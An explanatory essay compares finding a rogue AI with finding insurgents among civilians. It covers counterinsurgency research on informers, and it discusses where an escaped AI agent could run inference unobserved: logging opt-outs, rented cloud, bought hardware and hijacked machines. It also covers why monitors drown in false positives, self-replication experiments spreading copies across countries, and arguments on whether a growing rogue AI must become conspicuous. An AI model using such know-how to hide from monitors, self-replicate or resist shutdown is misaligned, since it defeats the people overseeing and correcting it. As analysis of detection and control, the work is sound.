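# Finding a rogue AI compared with finding insurgents among civilians

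## What each side has to hide

Governments fighting a rebellion often cannot tell the fighters from the civilians they live among. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether anyone could find an AI system running outside human control, and whether that would be easier or harder than finding fighters in a city.

An insurgent is a member of an armed movement that fights a government from within a civilian population. Insurgents mostly wear ordinary clothes and live in ordinary houses, so soldiers can't tell them from civilians by sight, a difficulty called the identification problem.

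A rogue AI is one that acts outside the control of its developer and of any authorised operator. Researchers more often use the term "loss of control". In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examine how people could detect it, mostly with public information. They interviewed 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They warn that "loss of control" is a loose term, covering both a chatbot that gets round one of its safeguards and a system that resists shutdown while gathering resources across the world. They leave out cases where a person directs an AI to do harm, because the adversary there is human. Writing in June 2026, before that summer's incidents, they had no confirmed case on which to test their methods.

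The study describes two scenarios. In one, an AI agent (a program in which a model plans and takes actions) escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. In the other, an institution such as a defence ministry gives an AI wide access to its own systems, and the AI's decisions drift away from what the ministry wants. The ministry knows which system is running and where, but it may not notice the drift. The comparison with insurgents fits the first scenario, because someone has to search for the escaped agent.

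An AI model's weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and whoever holds the file can run the model. Inference is running the model to produce output, as opposed to training it. Inference on a large model needs accelerators, which are chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) built for the calculations that AI models need. A signature is any observable trace, such as a traffic pattern or an electricity load, that can set a target apart from its surroundings. Saying that an AI "hides" its signatures does not imply that it has a mind. Bollinger and colleagues make the same reservation about describing AI in terms of goals and evasion, but they keep these terms because they offer a structured way to describe the problem.

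### Two lists of things to conceal

A fighter has to conceal his identity, movements, weapons, contacts and sources of money. He can suspend most of the activity that might expose him. If he buries his rifle and goes back to work, a patrol will see very little, but his neighbours may still know about him, which is why informers matter.

A rogue AI has to conceal its inference, network traffic, power draw and payments. It has no face or home village and, as Bollinger and colleagues point out, no ideology or circle of associates for an analyst to map. But some laboratory built it, and particular decisions about training and deployment shaped it. Investigators could trace it through those origins early on, but the connection would weaken as the system came to depend on its own computing.

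Inference is the one item on the list that a rogue AI cannot give up. Weights sitting on a disk do nothing, so an AI must compute to act, and the computing happens on a physical machine that draws power. The amount of computing depends on the model. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and some designs need seventy-two or more. The weights are also large. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic, according to the cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

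The spending a rogue AI would have to hide, however, could be small compared with what businesses ordinarily spend on computing. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent buying inference from a commercial provider might produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day for about $75. They caution that a rogue system might not pay at all.

### Where the inference could run

Who could see any of this depends mainly on whose machines do the work.

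If inference runs on a service provided by the AI's developer or another AI company, the weights stay in that company's data centre and the agent reaches the model over the internet. Each step of reasoning produces a request that the provider can log, so the provider can see more of the agent's activity than anyone else. The organisation that deployed the agent may have its own records of the tools the agent used. If a software vendor has built the agent into a product, the vendor can compare its behaviour across all customers, while each customer sees only how the agent behaves for them.

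Outsiders see far less. Bollinger and colleagues call an agent inside a company's cloud environment almost entirely opaque to an external observer. Outsiders can see somewhat more when the agent's software runs on one machine and relies on a provider elsewhere for its reasoning, because a network operator can in principle see connections to the provider's known addresses. But so many legitimate developers make the same connections that their volume alone is little help in identifying a rogue agent. Even the provider may not have a full record, since some providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs.

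The inference could instead run on hardware that someone has rented or bought for it. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, describes how an AI might arrange to run on an outside cloud company's machines, where its developer could no longer switch it off. The cloud company would have an account name, a payment record and a measure of how hard the accelerators are working, but it may not know what they are computing. It may also have verified the customer's identity.

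When a rogue AI runs on bought machines, the seller knows of the sale, the electricity supplier sees the power use and the internet provider sees the traffic, but none of them sees the model. Bollinger and colleagues say that an agent running entirely on local hardware leaves almost no external traces. The only outward record may be a complaint from someone who dealt with the agent and found it odd. Their interviewees thought this was less worrying than it sounds, for now, because models that fit on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 reason poorly.

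Finally, the inference could run on other people's compromised machines, where, as Aguirre also notes, "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there". The machine's owner pays for the electricity and the connection, and is best placed to notice that something is wrong. Security companies can sometimes see activity across many victims. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, an agent called Skynet attacked a decoy AI system that the security firm Symantec had set up to attract attackers. Criminals had built Skynet, so it was not a rogue AI in the sense used here, but it did run on hijacked AI services at the victims' expense. Symantec obtained the agent's full instructions through the decoy and counted more than 127,000 outside requests. It did not learn how many attackers there were or how many break-ins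 succeeded, so the size of the operation remained unknown.

The size of model that could operate this way is disputed. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic described experiments in which models with at most 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) managed many of the separate tasks of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. The company argued that such models might pool the computing power of cheap hijacked devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

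A single operation could also use several of these places at once. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study the detection of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, report that attackers already split their work between models from different companies. The requests each company sees may then look harmless. AI and cloud providers can observe activity at its source and network operators where it arrives, but they can see the whole operation only if they pool their information.

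### Rare targets and false alarms

Even an observer with a good view has trouble finding targets when they are rare. In a city of 1,000,000 people with 500 fighters, the base rate, meaning the share of true targets among everything searched, is 0.05%, or one person in 2,000. Suppose the authorities have a test, far better than most real ones, that catches 99% of fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of civilians.

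| | Number in the city | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| Civilians | 999,500 | 9,995 | 989,505 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,490 | 989,510 |

Of the 10,490 people flagged, 495 (4.7%) are fighters. The other 9,995 are false positives, innocent people whom the test wrongly flags. Soldiers who arrested everyone on the list would take about twenty civilians for each fighter. This happens even though the test is as accurate as specified, because civilians outnumber fighters so heavily that 1% of the civilians is a much bigger group than 99% of the fighters.

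In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true targets that the test catches and *f* the share of innocents that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The formula isn't specific to people, so every figure in the table stays the same if 1,000,000 servers or customer accounts replace the residents and 500 copies of a rogue AI replace the fighters. But nobody knows the base rate for rogue AI, and it may well be far lower. With 10 copies among the million accounts, the same test would produce about 10,010 flags, of which roughly one in a thousand would be correct. With no copies it would produce 10,000, so a cloud company could hardly tell the two situations apart by counting flags.

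Searchers can raise the share of correct flags by making the test stricter or adding a second one. For half the flags in the city to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 2,000. With 10 rogue copies among a million accounts, the limit would be about one innocent account in 100,000. If the authorities instead applied a second test of the same quality to the 10,490 people already flagged, about 490 fighters and 100 civilians would remain, and 83% of the flags would be correct. This works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. A company that runs heavy automated jobs all night might look suspicious on both its electricity load and its network traffic for the same innocent reason.

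Experience in computer security gives some reason for caution here. Engineers have long tried to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, but one security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that". Signatures that human analysts had written for known threats worked better. Mittelsteadt and colleagues find that almost nothing is known about such signatures for AI agents that conduct cyberattacks, and a rogue AI would presumably start with the same advantage.

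### From a trace to an arrest or a shutdown

To find a target, searchers must notice a trace, recognise what made it, locate its source and be able to act. A search can fail at any of these four points.

A patrol that digs up a rifle has noticed something, but recognition requires knowing whether the rifle belongs to an insurgent, a smuggler or a farmer. The patrol must then find the owner and have the force and legal authority to arrest him. An informer who names a man and his house supplies recognition and location together. Similarly, a network operator might notice strange connections without knowing whether a criminal, an authorised agent or a rogue AI was responsible for them. Establishing who or what carried out an observed act is called attribution, and it can come well after the first alarm even when the source is a large company's own laboratory. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue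 AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI linked it to its own test agents only after detecting unusual activity on 19 July.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions that they think any detection effort must answer, most of them about recognition: whether an activity comes from an agent or a person, whether the agent is within its authorised limits, whether it is malicious, what methods and models it uses, whether the incident belongs to a larger campaign, and who is responsible. None of the six is about where the machine is. Location still matters because, as they note elsewhere, defenders must identify the computing behind an attack before they can target it.

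A mistake at the recognition stage can lead to the wrong response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. RAND, the research organisation that ran the exercise, says they learned about one week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The scenario's designers chose that interval, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would take in a real attack.

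The two kinds of target differ most plainly when the authorities act against them. Jailing a fighter removes him from the city, but shutting down one computer achieves little against a rogue AI if working copies are running elsewhere, as Euronews (2026) reported of an experiment by the US group Palisade Research. The test machines had deliberate security flaws, so the result is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could spread against real defences. Distance was no obstacle, though, and in one run an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* relays the researchers' view that shutting down such an agent would be a jurisdictional nightmare. The authorities could know where every copy was and still need the cooperation of four governments to switch them off.

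## How human insurgents hide and how they are found

During China's war against Japan, the Communist leader Mao, in *On Guerrilla Warfare*, likened the people to water and guerrilla troops to the fish that live in it. He was writing about conduct rather than camouflage. Many people doubted that guerrillas could last long behind enemy lines, and Mao answered that they could if they kept on good terms with the inhabitants. His army's code told soldiers to return what they borrowed, replace what they broke and steal nothing from the people. He warned that undisciplined troops turn the people into enemies and then cannot live. Guerrillas who mistreated civilians could therefore lose the hiding place those civilians provided.

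David Galula, a French officer who had served in the Algerian War, looked at the same relationship from the government's side. His 1964 book on counterinsurgency probably shaped current American doctrine more than any other historical text, according to *David Galula in Algeria* (2023). The first law in Government Executive's *Five Rules of Counterinsurgency* (2007) is that the objective is the population. Galula expected active help from only a minority, who would come forward only if they thought the government would win. Since no government has enough troops for a whole country, he wanted the government to work area by area. In Military.com's *Excerpt* (2007) from his writing, soldiers who have settled in one place take a thorough census, enforce rules on the movement of people and goods, and gather intelligence on the insurgents' political agents.

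### What the neighbours know

Kalyvas explains in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* that the identification problem arises because fighters look like ordinary people and their neighbours stay silent. Sometimes the neighbours don't know that someone is an insurgent, especially if that person is a spy or clandestine agent. Much more often they know and keep quiet, out of sympathy or fear.

Soldiers who search without information from local people find very little. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. He also reprints three monthly counts from 1964, which total 206,516 minor operations and 1,348 contacts, or about one contact for every 153 operations. Governments can make up for poor information by spending heavily. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about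 a hundred poorly armed guerrillas, or roughly $100,000 each. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service revealed that 44% of its budget went on countering the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had around six hundred fighters.

Information about fighters can come from physical evidence, from coercion or from people who volunteer it. Photographs and captured documents take technical skill to obtain and are hard to interpret, and Kalyvas thinks they have limited value in contested areas. He finds no hard evidence on whether torture works, but many writers he cites judge it inefficient because victims make false confessions to stop the pain. He considers voluntary information the most common source and probably the most effective. According to one account he quotes from Northern Ireland, informers inside the IRA supplied more than two-thirds of the intelligence the authorities received.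 Casual tips from ordinary residents are more common than regular paid informers, who are expensive and, in the countryside, hard to recruit and easy to spot.

### How control produces tips

People who inform for one side may not prefer it. Kalyvas argues that wartime behaviour is weak evidence of preferences. His example is Hiep Hoa, a Vietnamese village where a farmer might attend a Communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local Communists reported that 90% of the villagers supported the revolution. The government's village chief reported that more than 95% had voted, almost all of them for anti-Communist candidates.

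Kalyvas thinks control predicts behaviour better. A side controls a place when its soldiers and officials can move around safely there day and night and keep the other side out. Control then affects behaviour in four steps.

1. One side gains enough control to stay. Its presence threatens people who help the enemy and protects those who might help it.
2. A resident who knows something judges whether it is safe to speak. The main danger is that the family of the man he names will denounce him to the other side, which they can do only if they can reach it.
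3. If speaking looks safe enough, he gives a name or a place, and the authorities can arrest or kill a particular person. Kalyvas calls force of this kind selective.
4. Other residents see that helping the insurgents brings punishment and that staying out of the fight does not. Fewer people help the insurgents, the authorities' control grows, and the next resident has less to fear.

British reports from the Greek Civil War illustrate the first two steps. In June 1947 the population of a largely anti-Communist area was losing confidence in the government and ready to give in to the guerrillas. In February 1949 a British military attaché described villagers as surly for the first few days after troops arrived. Once they realised the soldiers meant to stay this time, they cooperated more, particularly with intelligence.

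Starting the process is the hard part. A British officer in Malaya complained that the army needed information to act, needed the people's support to get information, and could not win that support until it had freed them from terrorism, which required acting. Kalyvas's theory also predicts, counterintuitively, that tips are most frequent where one side is dominant but not in full control. With full control, the authorities can detect disloyalty for themselves, and few people risk it. Where the two sides are equally strong, residents stay silent because either side could punish them, so the most evenly contested places yield the least information.

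Tips are also often wrong. People use them to settle private quarrels, and no army can check them all. Kalyvas thinks selective force can still work despite a fair number of mistakes, as long as residents believe that the authorities have local sources and are choosing their targets. In the Phoenix programme in Vietnam, the United States tried to kill, jail or win over members of the Communist apparatus one by one. A CIA operative claimed to have the names of 75% of the key members, but that doesn't show the names were right. Kalyvas warns that an army that moves towards selective force does not necessarily target the right people.

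### How indiscriminate force cuts off the tips

Soldiers who can't identify the guilty sometimes punish whoever lives nearby. In March 1944 the German occupiers of Greece announced that after any act of sabotage they would hang three residents of the closest village. The village would be spared if the culprits were caught within 48 hours or if it could show that it had actively opposed the sabotage. The occupiers meant to frighten people into informing. Kalyvas argues that commanders resort to such methods because they take far fewer resources than finding out who is responsible.

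Indiscriminate force removes civilians' reason to cooperate. If soldiers burn a village whatever its people do, informing doesn't make them safer, and the insurgents may be the only ones offering protection. Survivors also join the insurgents. After the Guatemalan army killed about fifty people in the village of La Estancia, forty young men and women left to join the guerrillas. Their relatives then had a personal reason not to inform, since families tend to support the side their children fight for. Kalyvas allows for an exception when one side is so much stronger that the other can't protect anyone.

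The best-known statistical test, Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?*, used weekly figures for each of Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. It drew on records of 19,961 incidents and 59,245 civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a nonprofit that tracks deaths through press, hospital and morgue reports. Condra and Shapiro separated civilians killed by Coalition forces from those killed in insurgent attacks on Coalition or government targets, and set aside sectarian murders and killings by unknown perpetrators. Insurgent attacks on the Coalition increased after Coalition forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents did.

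Condra and Shapiro infer that civilians punish insurgents who harm them by giving the government more information, and punish the Coalition by giving less. The researchers could not observe these tips directly. Anger or new recruits might explain why attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians, but it is harder to explain why attacks fell after insurgents killed civilians unless civilians changed their behavior. The reaction also depended on politics. Attacks did not fall after insurgent killings in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. The results for mixed areas are less clear, because Condra and Shapiro report no reaction against the Coalition there in their abstract but describe the relationships as strongest in those areas in their introduction.

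The effect was also brief. Condra and Shapiro (2010), an earlier draft of the paper, estimated that it lasted less than four weeks. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Shapiro told an audience in Washington that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties in Afghanistan meant one fewer attack in an average district over the next six weeks. Survey evidence from Afghanistan fits the same account. Shaver and Shapiro (2017) summarise work by Jason Lyall and colleagues in which people who said that international forces had harmed them were less likely to support those forces and more likely to support the Taliban.

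Lyall also produced the main contrary result. He found that random Russian artillery fire on villages in Chechnya reduced later insurgent activity in those villages. The finding is compatible with Kalyvas's exception, since the insurgents could not shield a village from artillery. It also means that indiscriminate violence tends to be counterproductive but is not always so.

### Armies that seldom meet anyone

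An army can lose information without harming anyone if its soldiers rarely talk to the population. In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 to explain why governments had become much worse at defeating them, and they attribute the change to how armies supply themselves. Until the First World War, most armies bought, requisitioned or looted their food and fodder from people near the fighting. This was often brutal, but it taught soldiers the local languages and rivalries. An army that relies on trucks and tanks brings its supplies from elsewhere, and Lyall and Wilson say it suffers from "information starvation" as a result.

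For 167 of the wars fought after 1917, there are figures for the state's soldiers and armoured vehicles in the year before the fighting began. The study sorts these armies into four groups, from the least mechanised, with at least 834 soldiers per vehicle, to the most mechanised, with between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanised group was associated with a 50% fall in the estimated probability that the government would win, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from a 7% fall to an 89% fall. The association held after controlling for the state's power, its form of government, foreign support for the insurgents and the decade of the war. Mountains made no measurable difference. After 1945, governments did worse in areas with more languages, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in talking to people.

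After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while those that used fewer or none won 41 of 103. Governments may send helicopters to the wars that are hardest to win, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the vehicle counts from before each war.

To test whether information was the missing link, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles for 17,000 soldiers. The 101st Air Assault Division had 296 vehicles, mostly unarmoured, for 20,000 soldiers. The 101st ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, and 40 to 90 of them included Iraqi forces who knew the language. The vast majority of the patrols were on foot, and one soldier from the division said that "it's impossible to conduct 'eye/hand' contact at 20-30 miles an hour". The 101st also set up an anonymous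 telephone line for tips and gave out the number on patrol. The 4th belonged to a task force of 35,000 that averaged 169 patrols a day, and its own soldiers usually stayed in their vehicles.

Officers of the 101st also noticed that information dried up towards the end of their tour. Iraqis expected the division to leave and did not yet trust its replacement, so they cut their ties, much as Kalyvas's account of informers' safety would predict.

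Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive. They had survey answers from only 25 soldiers and marines, and the 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals. Later work by Van Wie and Jacob Walden on American and British units in Iraq suggests that both the number of vehicles and what commanders do with their forces matter.

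### Mobile phones in Iraq and Africa

If informers' safety limits what the authorities learn, a safer way to pass on tips should reduce violence. Mobile phones offer one, since a resident can call or text in private without being seen meeting a soldier. But phones also help insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs. Insurgents disagreed about which effect was larger. In Iraq they attacked the water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and even threatened companies that were slow to build it. In Afghanistan the Taliban ordered companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call in tips.

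Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, tested how phone coverage affected insurgent violence in Iraq, using data on the network's growth between 2004 and 2009. Across whole districts, better coverage was associated with fewer insurgent attacks for most of the war. They also compared attacks within a few kilometres of individual towers before and after each tower began to operate. Bomb attacks dropped sharply around towers that brought substantial new coverage, but not around towers that only added capacity where coverage already existed. If the company had been building wherever the fighting was dying down, attacks should have dropped around both kinds of tower. New coverage reduced violence by about 40% from the average in the areas that received it, and a tower cost only $50,000 to $200,000.

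Shapiro and Weidmann explain the result with a model of three parties. Insurgents attack, the government fights them and provides services, and civilians decide whether to inform. Civilians become more willing to inform as attacks do more harm to their community, so insurgents can do only as much harm as civilians will tolerate without informing. Phones lower that limit by making it harder for insurgents to find and punish informers. They also let the government track and intercept insurgents' calls, so that it can strike with less harm to bystanders. Shapiro and Weidmann can't separate the effect of tips from the effect of tracking, because the American military keeps its records of both secret.

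The opposite association appears in Africa. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach (2013) divided the continent into squares 55 kilometres wide. In squares that gained phone coverage, the probability that a conflict database recorded any armed event in the following year rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

Measurement may explain part of the difference. Shapiro and Weidmann point out that people with phones report violence more often, so new phone coverage can reveal fighting that would otherwise go unrecorded. News reports also tend to place an event at the nearest large town, where companies build their networks first. Shapiro and Weidmann doubt that better reporting accounts for the whole African result, but they expect the true effect to be substantially smaller than the published one.

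The other explanation is that a tip is useful only to a government that can act on it. In Iraq, American and Iraqi forces could raid a house after a phone call. Many African governments lack the means to do this, so phones there would mainly help insurgents organise. Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* also attributes the differences between countries to these two competing effects. If so, the Iraqi and African findings could both be right. But nobody has shown this directly by comparing African areas where the government could respond to tips with areas where it could not.

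### Secrecy against control

Insurgents belong to organisations, and running an organisation leaves traces. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), Jacob Shapiro, who co-wrote both of the statistical studies of Iraq, argues that leaders of covert groups have to trade secrecy for control. A leader wants members to attack the right targets, use no more violence than serves the cause and spend the group's money as intended, but members may want more violence than he does or keep some of the money. To check on them, he needs meetings, reports and accounts, all of which the authorities can intercept or capture.

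If a leader gives up the checks on his members, the group becomes harder to find but also harder to direct. How far he goes depends on how much he distrusts his members and how dangerous it is to communicate with them. The authorities can therefore weaken a group without catching anyone, by making communication so risky that its leaders lose control. Unrestrained members may kill more civilians, and in Iraq, according to Condra and Shapiro, insurgents who did so were able to carry out fewer attacks afterwards.

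Phones make the trade-off sharper. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* notes that insurgent leaders can use them to monitor the rank and file, but every extra call is another one the government can intercept. Phone tracking helped American forces find and kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006.

A movement that wants to grow has a similar problem, because any recruit may be an informer. The CIA's *Insurgent Counterintelligence* finds that Mao wanted the movement to stay open to newcomers and also to guard against infiltration, and that he recognised this contradiction but did not resolve it. In practice, insurgents keep their public activities separate from their secret ones and let as few people as possible know who an area coordinator is or where he lives.

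These precautions often fail. Kalyvas reports that between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action. By 1983 Afghanistan's Communist government had placed 1,300 agents in insurgent units. Fear of informers can also do great damage. Communist rebels in the Philippines killed hundreds of their own members and supporters in a purge between 1986 and 1988.

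### Fingerprints and call records

To depend less on informers, American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of faces at checkpoints, on patrol and in detention centres. Fingerprints can identify a fighter even if he changes his name, and a print on part of a bomb can connect him to an attack that nobody saw. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that American forces had registered more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan since 2004 and had used biometrics to identify about 3,000 known enemy combatants, or roughly one for every 370 people registered.

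Biometrics can establish who someone is, but not which side he is on. A fighter with no record and no link to an earlier attack passes through a checkpoint like anyone else. A search of a large database can also turn up an innocent person whose prints closely resemble the suspect's. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and held him for two weeks before Spanish police identified someone else. The records can also endanger informers. When the Taliban took power in 2021, they seized American biometric devices, which raised fears that they would use the devices to find Afghans who had helped the Coalition.

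Phone metadata, the record of who called whom, when and from where, lets analysts look for fighters without knowing what anyone said. It is most useful when they already have a suspect's number and want to find his contacts. Picking out unknown fighters from their habits is much harder. In 2015 The Intercept published slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and made calls like al-Qaeda couriers. The programme gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. A reporter who covers militants travels to the same places and calls some of the same people, so his records look much like a courier's.

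The NSA's own tests show the scale of the base-rate problem. One version of the method missed half the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, which would be about 99,000 of 55 million phone users. A refined version wrongly flagged 0.008%, or about 4,400 people, which is probably still far more than the number of couriers.

### How fighters are usually found

No public record shows how governments found each fighter they captured, and one is unlikely to appear because intelligence work is secret. The available evidence still suggests that governments got their information mainly from people. Patrols in Vietnam almost never ran into the enemy unaided, the 101st learned more on foot than other units did from their vehicles, and attacks in Iraq fell when residents gained a safer way to pass on information. Technology seems to have been most useful when it protected informers or helped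 follow up a lead someone already had. The evidence is weakest on this last point, because governments are especially reluctant to disclose successful interceptions.

A government can find many insurgents and still not defeat their movement. In Lyall and Wilson's data, great powers defeated 81% of the insurgencies they faced before the First World War and 40% of those they faced afterwards. Other states' success rate fell from 80% to 33%. A government counts as the winner only if it destroyed the insurgents' organisation or ended the war without political concessions, so a compromise does not count as a win. In the later period, therefore, most of these movements either won or gained something from a much stronger opponent, some of them after losing most of the battles.

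These percentages probably make insurgents look more durable than they are, because the data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They exclude, for example, a group whose members the police arrested in its first month. The data also exclude wars that were still going on at the start of 2006, which has the opposite effect, because those insurgents had survived until then.

Foreign help made insurgents much more likely to survive. In the wars after 1917, the government's estimated chance of winning was 87% lower when insurgents had both outside aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country than when they had neither. A refuge protects fighters even when the government knows exactly where they are, because its soldiers can't cross the border to arrest them.

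## The view that a rogue AI is easier to find

The insurgents who last longest have a refuge across a border or neighbours who don't report them. Some researchers think a rogue AI would have much less protection, because it would depend on hardware that other people make, supply with electricity and usually own.

The view took shape in reply to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), which argued that people who work on AI safety were neglecting AI that can gather resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. Segerie thought the world was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered in a comment that he did not find the threat compelling. He wrote that such systems would be "operating at the fringes of human society", constantly fighting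 people's efforts to detect them and shut them down. At the same time, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. Any that grew large enough to spend serious money would also have to fool the police and the wider public.

Ngo was mainly arguing about priorities. He worried more about the millions of AI systems that people would deliberately assign to sensitive tasks than about a rogue AI. To make that argument, he only had to show that a rogue AI would stay weak, not that investigators would find every copy.

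### The argument step by step

Ngo did not set out formal premises, but the case that he and others make comes to this:

1. A rogue AI cannot act without hardware.
2. Hardware, electricity and rented space leave records with whoever supplies them.
3. A rogue AI that grows needs more of all these, so it leaves more records and more people have a chance to notice it.
4. A rogue AI that stays small falls behind the systems that companies run openly, and so becomes less dangerous relative to them.

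If all four claims are true, a rogue AI has to be either conspicuous or weak. Nobody in the discussion disputed that it needs hardware, but the other three claims are more open to doubt.

Records help only if someone reads them and wants to act. One participant knew of no law that forbids an autonomous AI from existing, and was only about 60% confident that people would try to hunt down all such systems. If the systems behaved like small, law-abiding companies, governments might leave them alone. Ngo replied that the response would depend on scale, and that an operation using millions of dollars' worth of computing would be exposed in many ways. But even a large company can be slow to read its own records, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face intrusion.

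The claim that a small rogue AI would fall behind assumes that larger developers keep advancing. Ngo compared worrying about rogue AI to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. The smaller programme could cause trouble, but it would fall further behind the larger ones. Critics pointed out that the gap would shrink if the large AI companies agreed to stop, since a rogue AI might keep improving and would have no employees for investigators to track. Ngo answered that a world able to halt the companies could also easily restrict rogue systems. One critic accepted that this would reduce the danger, but still thought that powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

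Another participant asked why a rogue AI that was good at hacking would need to improve itself, when it could steal the companies' progress. Theft would remove much of the handicap. But the best models are the largest, so an AI that stole one would need more hardware to run it, and would again face the problem of staying unnoticed.

### Why growth makes a rogue AI easier to notice

One of Ngo's critics suggested that rogue AIs would have an advantage no human organisation has ever had, a vast supply of fairly skilled labour. Ngo replied, "The more labor they have, the more detectable they are". A rogue AI's workers are running copies of a model, so each one it adds needs more accelerator capacity, whereas an insurgent movement can recruit sympathisers who already have houses and jobs.

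This supports the idea that growth is risky, but it doesn't follow that investigators could remove the whole operation. Suppose they have a 1% chance each month of noticing any given copy. After noticing one, they run a search that finds each copy with 95% probability. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the copies are independent.

| Copies running | Chance of noticing at least one in a month | Chance that the search finds every copy |
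|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | practically zero |

With *n* copies, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of finding them all is 0.95ⁿ. Going from 10 copies to 100 makes investigators more than six times as likely to notice at least one, but about a hundred times less likely to find them all. Real copies might not be independent. If they all used one cloud account, a single discovery could expose them all, and investigators would do far better than the figures in the table.

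Investigators could also search repeatedly, but they would have to remove copies faster than the survivors replaced them. If the copies multiply by 10% a month, and the share investigators remove rises with the number running, from 1% a month at 10 copies to 10% at 100, the number settles at about 100. To eliminate them all, investigators would need to remove copies faster than they multiply even when only a few are left, which on Ngo's argument is when investigators have the least evidence.

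Ngo's claim about labour is therefore better evidence that people could limit a rogue AI's size than that they could eradicate it. One of his critics argued that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, but agreed that the world could probably deny them most of the supply of accelerators. The AIs' position would also worsen over time, as people handled newer and better chips more carefully.

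### Turchin's three conflicting tasks

In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Alexey Turchin reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that to take over the world, a rogue AI would have to hide from people and other AIs, improve itself, and accumulate money, allies, computing power and robots. Large training runs would improve it but make it easier to detect. Gathering resources would also expose it, and would take effort away from self-improvement. If it neither improved itself nor gathered resources, it would have no advantage over other AIs. Turchin describes a rogue AI as in some sense an ordinary AI start-up that must also conceal its owners and final goals.

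Turchin's summary calls the tasks mutually exclusive, which is stronger than his argument, because he goes on to say that a rogue AI could plan separate periods for hiding, improving itself and gathering resources. This would take time, and other AI projects would keep advancing in the meantime. Turchin doesn't find this reassuring, because he expects the advantage to go to an AI that pretends to be loyal and makes a pact with the billionaire who owns it. That AI would have all the computing power it wanted and no need to hide.

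A reader objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, because outsiders know no details of the runs at companies such as SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin agreed but added that these companies' data centre suppliers presumably know who the customer is. Hiding a run from the public is much easier than hiding it from a supplier, though the supplier may know only the name of a front company.

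Jacob Shapiro describes a comparable trade-off between secrecy and control in covert human groups, whose leaders expose themselves by supervising their members. Turchin and Ngo argue that a rogue AI's work would itself expose it, because even perfectly obedient copies would need hardware. Lying low would also be riskier for a rogue AI. An insurgent group that stops operating for a year may face much the same government when it resumes, but a rogue AI would face newer models, some of them used by the people looking for it.

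But Turchin's conflict applies fully only to an AI that is trying to win. An AI that merely persisted could avoid two of the three tasks, training successors and building up a fortune, which would make it less dangerous but harder to find.

### Rohlf's argument from computing and money

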